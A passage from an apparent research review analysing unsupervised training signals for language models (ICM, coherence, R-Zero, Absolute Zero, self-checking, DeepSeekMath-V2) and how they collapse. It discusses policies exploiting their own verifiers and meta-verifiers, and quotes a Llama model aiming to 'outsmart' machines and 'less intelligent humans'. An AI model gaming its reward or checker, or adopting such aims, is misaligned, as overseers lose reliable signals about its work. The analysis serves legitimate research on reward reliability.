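Simpler methods do nearly as well on the same datasets. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) broke ICM into its components to find out which ones matter. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so this part of the gain comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

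In their best simple method, the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the program enforces the consistency rules between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly by predicting new labels from old ones. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, another person replicating the work also found that consistency mattered more, along with words such as "truthfulness" in the prompt.

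A further problem with ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is that the result isn't purely unsupervised. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset uses the correct labels to decide which answers must share a label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the rule forces the wrong answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to have the same label. Once the model identifies London as wrong, the program can mark the other three as false too, even if the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

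They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and ended near 60%. Wen and colleagues had reported that one of their coauthors successfully replicated ICM with different code and the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, so the method can work. But it may be more fragile than the main results suggest, and someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search.

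ICM is also slow because each step requires the model to predict every existing label again. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four H200 chips, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Does choosing the labels first prevent collapse?

The original algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed during the search, so the model can't learn to make its answers easier to predict, as a policy can when training recomputes its rewards. This removes one possible cause of collapse, but the search can still pick bad labels. In the failed replication on Alpaca, accuracy fell below chance before any training took place. The cause is unknown, and without a record of U we can't tell whether the score kept rising as accuracy fell.

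Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a model by labelling 512 examples, training on them, and using the updated model to label the next 512. With about 2,000 examples, this nearly matched training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while most of the self-labelling runs gained nothing and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes. Labelling everything once and then training avoided the collapse, as it did for majority voting. But in the runs that began with examples in the prompt, the larger dataset still brought no improvement over the smaller one.

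The fold method falls between these two designs. Its labels stay fixed while each copy trains, and each copy judges examples whose current labels it wasn't just trained on. It also changes the labels far less often than majority-vote training does.

However, the published algorithm weakens this protection after the first round. Step 4 trains the model on every label, including those in the folds that the next round will hold out. The copies in the next round start from that model, so they may repeat mistakes they were already trained on. Starting every copy from the original pretrained weights would avoid this.

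The fold method also drops the test that accepts or rejects each change, and it begins by labelling the whole dataset at once. Wen and colleagues found that starting the original algorithm this way often left the search stuck with poor labels. Fine-tuning may be less prone to this problem, but they report results only for the finished reward models, not label accuracy after each round. The fold method keeps some of ICM's advantage, but nobody has shown how much.

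Training an assistant adds another opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant was trained for 250,000 episodes against its reward model, so the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured could occur.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

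χ = Σ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, the n − 1 earlier examples with their answers)

Mutual predictability predicts each answer from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models, χ is the log-probability of the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model.

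In the example with four claims, the correct labels take 0.3 bits and the reversed ones take 3.4. Coherence counts the extra bits needed for the reversed labelling's unlikely first labels, and those bits stay in the total as more examples are added. Coherence is therefore better than mutual predictability at excluding a consistent but unlikely view.

The theory treats short descriptions as a protection against overfitting. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a set's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all of them is at most

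√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)]

For 2,560 labels that the model predicts with 95% probability each, the description takes 189 bits. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 44 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. With no known answers, which is the case ICM is meant for, the formula gives no guarantee.

In their main theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that, within this family of methods, the model with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generates the correct answers gives the best worst-case bound on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The theorem applies only when log₂(1/δ) is far larger than the description length. With a description of 189 bits, the guarantee would have to cover failures much rarer than 1 in 10⁵⁷, so it is a poor guide to ordinary performance. The researchers caution that a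 better lower bound doesn't prove better results in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting.

One proposed explanation for how coherence could work without any labels is that pretraining has already supplied them. This is a conjecture, supported by a heuristic argument. It also assumes that the pretrained model is close to the truth, but pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. When people often repeat a falsehood, a good model of text may score the falsehood as more coherent than the truth.

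Qiu and colleagues consider this objection, using conspiracy theories as an example, and reply that most false views conflict with something in the pretraining data, which makes them less coherent. That seems right for isolated false claims, but it is less convincing for a widespread view with its own supporting literature. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining is enough to identify the correct view.

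In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 GSM8K questions, with some of its other answers in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, about 10 points above the final average, but finding that round requires the correct answers. Accuracy on separate test questions also rose, from about 30% to 40%.

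In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate set. Drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt reduced this collapse, much as a KL penalty would. The weights never changed in these experiments, so optimizing too hard for coherence can cause collapse even without training.

### When a false view is easier to find

Wen and colleagues built a task that ICM was certain to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. Their instructions were only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. They say this preference isn't "salient" to the pretrained model, meaning that the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. A person still has to describe the goal, in a task description or a constitution, and check that the model interprets it as intended.

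Guessing is a fairly harmless failure. It would be worse if another concept were more salient to the model than the truth, since the labels could then be consistent, predictable and wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods that use no labels for the task. One was simply to feed a model's labels back into its prompt, which they used in place of ICM because it takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

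One dataset contains public statements with labels for both factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes of the model's internal activations.

A milder version of the problem appeared in mathematics. The researchers gave each GSM8K prompt a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. This fits the idea that more salient distractions do more harm.

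These are the clearest cases so far of a coherent but false labelling scoring higher than the true one. The researchers didn't run ICM, so the cases are only indirect evidence about it, and the model they tested had only 8 billion parameters. But ICM also chooses labels by how well the model can predict them from other labels, and none of its consistency rules would prevent it from sorting statements by politics.

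Two further tests challenge the assumption that a dataset contains clear examples of both true and false claims. In one, the methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after seeing a set of examples of which at least 99% were safe. No method that learned from these examples ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a small outside signal from an easy task can help a good deal, but the probe reached only 67% with the smaller model.

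The other test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods had about as much confidence in their answers on the opinions as on the mathematics. ICM has to mark every claim true or false, including opinions like these.

Moral questions raise the same difficulty. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to three moral benchmarks, partly because competing moral frameworks make correct labels hard to construct. But if people can't agree on correct labels, they also can't easily check whether a coherent set is right.

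Canavan and colleagues tried combining several methods and adding labels from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels. Training collapse tends to produce a sudden jump in the reward, which can serve as a warning, but a model that sorts claims by politics from the start would produce no such jump because its labels would look coherent throughout.

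## Models that write their own problems, with and without an outside check

ICM and majority voting both need questions that somebody has collected. A model eventually learns most of what it can from a fixed collection, so some researchers have the model write its own problems as well. The questions can then get harder as the model improves, but they can also shift toward ones on which its reward is misleading.

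### R-Zero: rewarding questions that split the vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of the same base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Each round has three steps:

1. The Challenger trains while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and the Challenger earns the most when half of the answers agree.
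2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the Solver's ten answers match the most common one, and stores that answer as the label.
3. The Solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which 5 of 10 answers agree earns 1, and one on which 9 agree earns 0.2.

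The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.57 on seven mathematics tests before training. The researchers measured how many labels were right by having Gemini, a Google model, answer the same questions. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Two models: test score | Two models: correct labels | One model: test score | One model: correct labels |
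|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

With two models, the score kept rising through round 3, when more than half of the labels were wrong, and then fell. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen models can learn from many wrong labels if the labels stay fixed during training. With another model, the labels were worse in every round and its score peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

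### Why uncertain questions get unreliable labels

The Challenger's reward depends on how much the answers agree, not on whether they are right. Suppose each question has only two plausible answers, and the program breaks ties at random. The table shows what happens with ten answers per question.

| Chance that one answer is right | Challenger's average reward | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
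| 90% | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 90% |
| 55% | 0.74 | 62% |
| 45% | 0.74 | 38% |

The reward is highest for questions whose label is about as likely to be wrong as right. It is also the same for questions the Solver usually gets wrong as for those it usually gets right. The filter in step 2 makes this worse by discarding questions on which 8 or more answers agree, which have the most reliable labels. But it also removes questions on which almost no answers agree, many of which are probably ambiguous or impossible. Without the filter, the average on three general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the untrained model's 26.34.

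Huang and colleagues justify aiming for one half with a lower bound on how far the Solver is from an optimal policy:

KL(Solver ‖ optimal policy) ≥ p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²)

The right-hand side is largest when p̂ is ½. But the optimal policy here is the one that best matches the label, so the bound describes how much the Solver can learn to agree with its own majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

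They attribute the worsening labels to harder questions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds. The untrained model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 48.0% to 52.5% and then fell to 44.0%, so the second set doesn't seem to have been harder than the first. Each set had only 200 questions, so chance could explain part of this pattern. The pattern would also fit a shift toward questions that tend to draw the vote to a wrong answer.

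It isn't clear that wrong labels caused the fall in round 4. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels can't be the only cause, because a 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. The smaller model's score fell one round later, when 53.4% of its labels were right, so the difference is smaller than they claim, but there is still no single level of label accuracy at which decline begins. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases.

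*R-Zero* therefore directly measures errors in the training signal and provides some evidence about capability erosion. After three rounds of mathematics training, the 4B model's MMLU-Pro score had risen from 50.58 to 55.47, compared with 57.03 after training on human-labelled mathematics. But the paper gives no general scores for round 4, when any damage would be easiest to see. In earlier results on the project page, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 53.75 in round 2 to 51.53 in round 3 while mathematics improved, which may point to a problem. The researchers later revised these scores, and the revised ones don't cover each round separately.

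Some later systems bring back outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger up to five examples from an outside dataset. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which takes its questions and reference answers from documents.

### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also have a model write its own tasks, but a Python interpreter works out the answers. Each task has a program, an input and an output. One model writes the tasks and solves them, and there are three types:

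- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output. For example, if the program adds up the squares of a list and the input is [1, 2, 3], the answer is 14.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any list whose squares add up to 14 counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on pairs the model hasn't seen.

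Before accepting a deduction or abduction task, Python checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. If s is the solver's average success rate on a task, the reward for writing that task is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

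A task that the solver completes once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it completes half the time earns 0.5. The formula therefore favors the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes complete, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty.

Unlike R-Zero's reward, this one doesn't select for bad labels. Python answers hard deduction tasks as reliably as easy ones, so the tasks can get harder without the labels getting worse.

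The table shows average scores before and after training. The mathematics column covers six tests, although the training tasks were all about code.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The large gains in mathematics may partly come from better formatting, as with other rewards on Qwen models. Learning to write tasks contributed little. Training only the solver role of Qwen2.5-7B raised its overall average from 39.8 to 45.4, while the full method raised it to 46.8.

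Zhao and colleagues didn't measure error amplification, though running the code rules out most wrong labels. Their tests show no broad loss of ability in code or mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell on only one test, the programming test HumanEval+, from 73.2 to 71.3. They didn't test factual knowledge or languages.

A model can make a good start without an outside check. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.93 on mathematics with R-Zero, which has no outside check, and 46.42 with Absolute Zero, which has one. R-Zero had the advantage of practicing mathematics directly, but the comparison still suggests looking for the benefits of checking in longer runs.

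### What running a program doesn't check

Python can verify an answer but not whether the question was worth asking. A program that applies twenty arbitrary operations to a number is valid, predictable and difficult, but solving it may teach the model little. Because the reward favors difficulty, training can push the model toward such tasks.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) argues that self-play stops improving in long runs because the problem-writer settles on artificially complex problems that don't help the solver. To prevent this, it gives the model a third role, the Guide, which scores new problems by how natural they are and how relevant they are to a set of unsolved target problems. The solver works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter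 model did with four attempts at each. The model is still scoring its own problems and could favor the wrong ones, but Lean rejects false proofs whatever the Guide's scores. The target problems also provide a signal from outside the model.

A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, shows a simpler failure on number puzzles. The problem-writer ended up producing problems at a single, hard level, and the solver got steadily worse during training. The solver's average accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for the baseline. Rewarding variety more strongly and making half of each batch curated problems brought accuracy back to 58.3%.

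Execution also doesn't check the reasoning behind a task or an answer. While planning a new task, the Llama model trained by Zhao and colleagues wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward does nothing to discourage such text if the resulting task is valid and suitably difficult. However, one passage doesn't show that training gave the model harmful goals.

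### Longer runs: checking the question or the answer

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject bad tasks and to grade answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses in runs of up to 700 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base. The solver predicted the output of programs the model had written. Each answer was rewarded either for correctness or for agreement, the share of the solver's 16 answers that matched it. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

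They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows final accuracy, with ranges where they tried two rewards for the problem-writer.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
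| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |
| Untrained model | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Without the filter, the Python training data filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how the computer displays decimals, so even the true-output reward carried little information. With the agreement reward, the model converged on whatever answers were easiest to agree on, and within about 200 steps its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct. In the artificial language, where outputs can't be ambiguous, only the agreement reward caused a collapse.

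A problem-writer with access to true outputs made the results worse when the solver used agreement and the filter was off. Pu and colleagues argue that its cleaner tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. So an outside signal in one part of the system doesn't necessarily protect the rest.

They conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward. I think this is too broad. DAPO's problems were written for competitions and have definite answers, yet majority-vote training collapsed on them. At 8 problems per step, their 700 steps covered 5,600 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model reached its peak on DAPO only after 6,400 to 9,600. The filter clearly prevented an early collapse, but a longer run might still have failed.

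With the filter on, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old tasks, and eventually stopped improving. By the end of a filtered run with the agreement reward, fewer than 1% of newly written tasks entered the training data, and loosening the filter didn't help.

This study measured error amplification directly, as the gap between agreement and true accuracy. When the filter let through 5% of the failed programs, that gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. A broad average can hide the near-total failure of one skill. When the filter let through 40% of the failed programs, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.004, but an average over several tests was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

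The evidence on whether models lose existing skills is narrower. The researchers tested two skills outside the training task, code writing and input prediction. Both improved with the filter and collapsed without it, so the damage spread to related skills. The researchers didn't test general knowledge or whether the lost skills could be recovered.

### Countdown: a model that checks its own arithmetic

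He et al. tested whether a model can replace Python as the checker when checking is easy. They used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 23, one solution is 3 × 5 + 8. Finding it may take several attempts, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote a solution, a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct, and its yes-or-no answer became the reward. Other runs used the trajectory-level entropy reward or a reward from a program that computed the true result.

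Both models did much better with self-checking than with the entropy reward. Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the true result, dropped at around step 200. He and colleagues interpret this drop as the policy exploiting the verifier. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising.

The rising true reward is better evidence that the checks were useful than a reward accuracy slightly above 0.5. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a checker that approves everything has a reward accuracy of 0.6 but gives the policy nothing to learn from. A weak checker can still help if it approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the checker approves 90% of those and 80% of the wrong ones. Its reward accuracy is only 0.55, but correct solutions earn 0.1 more on average.

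He et al. group this method with external rewards, such as executing code, because it exploits the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking an answer. They argue that external checkers stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a calculator, but the checker here is the model being trained, which can make arithmetic mistakes or misread the instructions. Its judgment is therefore an internal reward under this report's definition.

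The experiment shows that an internal reward can be much more useful when checking is easy, but not that the checker is independent of the policy. The dip in reward accuracy suggests that the policy could exploit the checker. The choice of checking prompt also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of the two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with both. The paper doesn't compare the model's verdicts with those of a fixed copy or a different model of similar skill, a comparison that would help to show how much independence matters.

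Reward accuracy gives a partial measurement of error amplification. The only ability tested was Countdown, so the experiment provides no evidence about erosion.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: when checking is hard

Checking a written proof can take nearly as much skill as writing it, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

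They first trained the verifier with help from experts. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians graded a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier received a higher reward the closer its grade was to theirs. But it could grade a flawed proof correctly while reporting a flaw that wasn't there, so experts also graded its explanations. The researchers used those grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported flaws are real.

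With the meta-verifier's score added to the reward, the average quality of explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also scored that quality, so some of the gain could come from learning to satisfy it.

The proof-writing model then learned to write a proof and grade it honestly. Leaving out a formatting check, its reward was

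R = 0.76 · (verifier's grade) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own grade) · (quality of its explanation)

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model can still get a reward of 0.24 by admitting that the proof fails and explaining why, but it gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This rewards honesty only to the extent that the verifier is right.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. For the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human grading with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification checked whether the flaws it reported were real. Each proof got the lowest grade supported by enough confirmed reports, or a perfect grade if no reports were confirmed. The procedure discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

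Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier never recognizes a kind of flaw, more checks don't help, and the proof gets a perfect grade. This risk is greater because the proof-writer and the verifier aren't independent. In each round, the proof-writer starts from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills.

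The final results suggest that such errors didn't become dominant. Human experts graded the model's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, with 64 starting proofs per problem, 64 examinations of each and up to 16 rounds of revision.

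Expert grading is much stronger evidence than a score from the model's own verifier, which Shao and colleagues used in some of their other comparisons. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but don't give an error rate for each round. We therefore know that the final model could write excellent proofs, but not whether particular mistakes became more common during training. They tested only mathematical proofs, so the results don't show whether the model lost other abilities.
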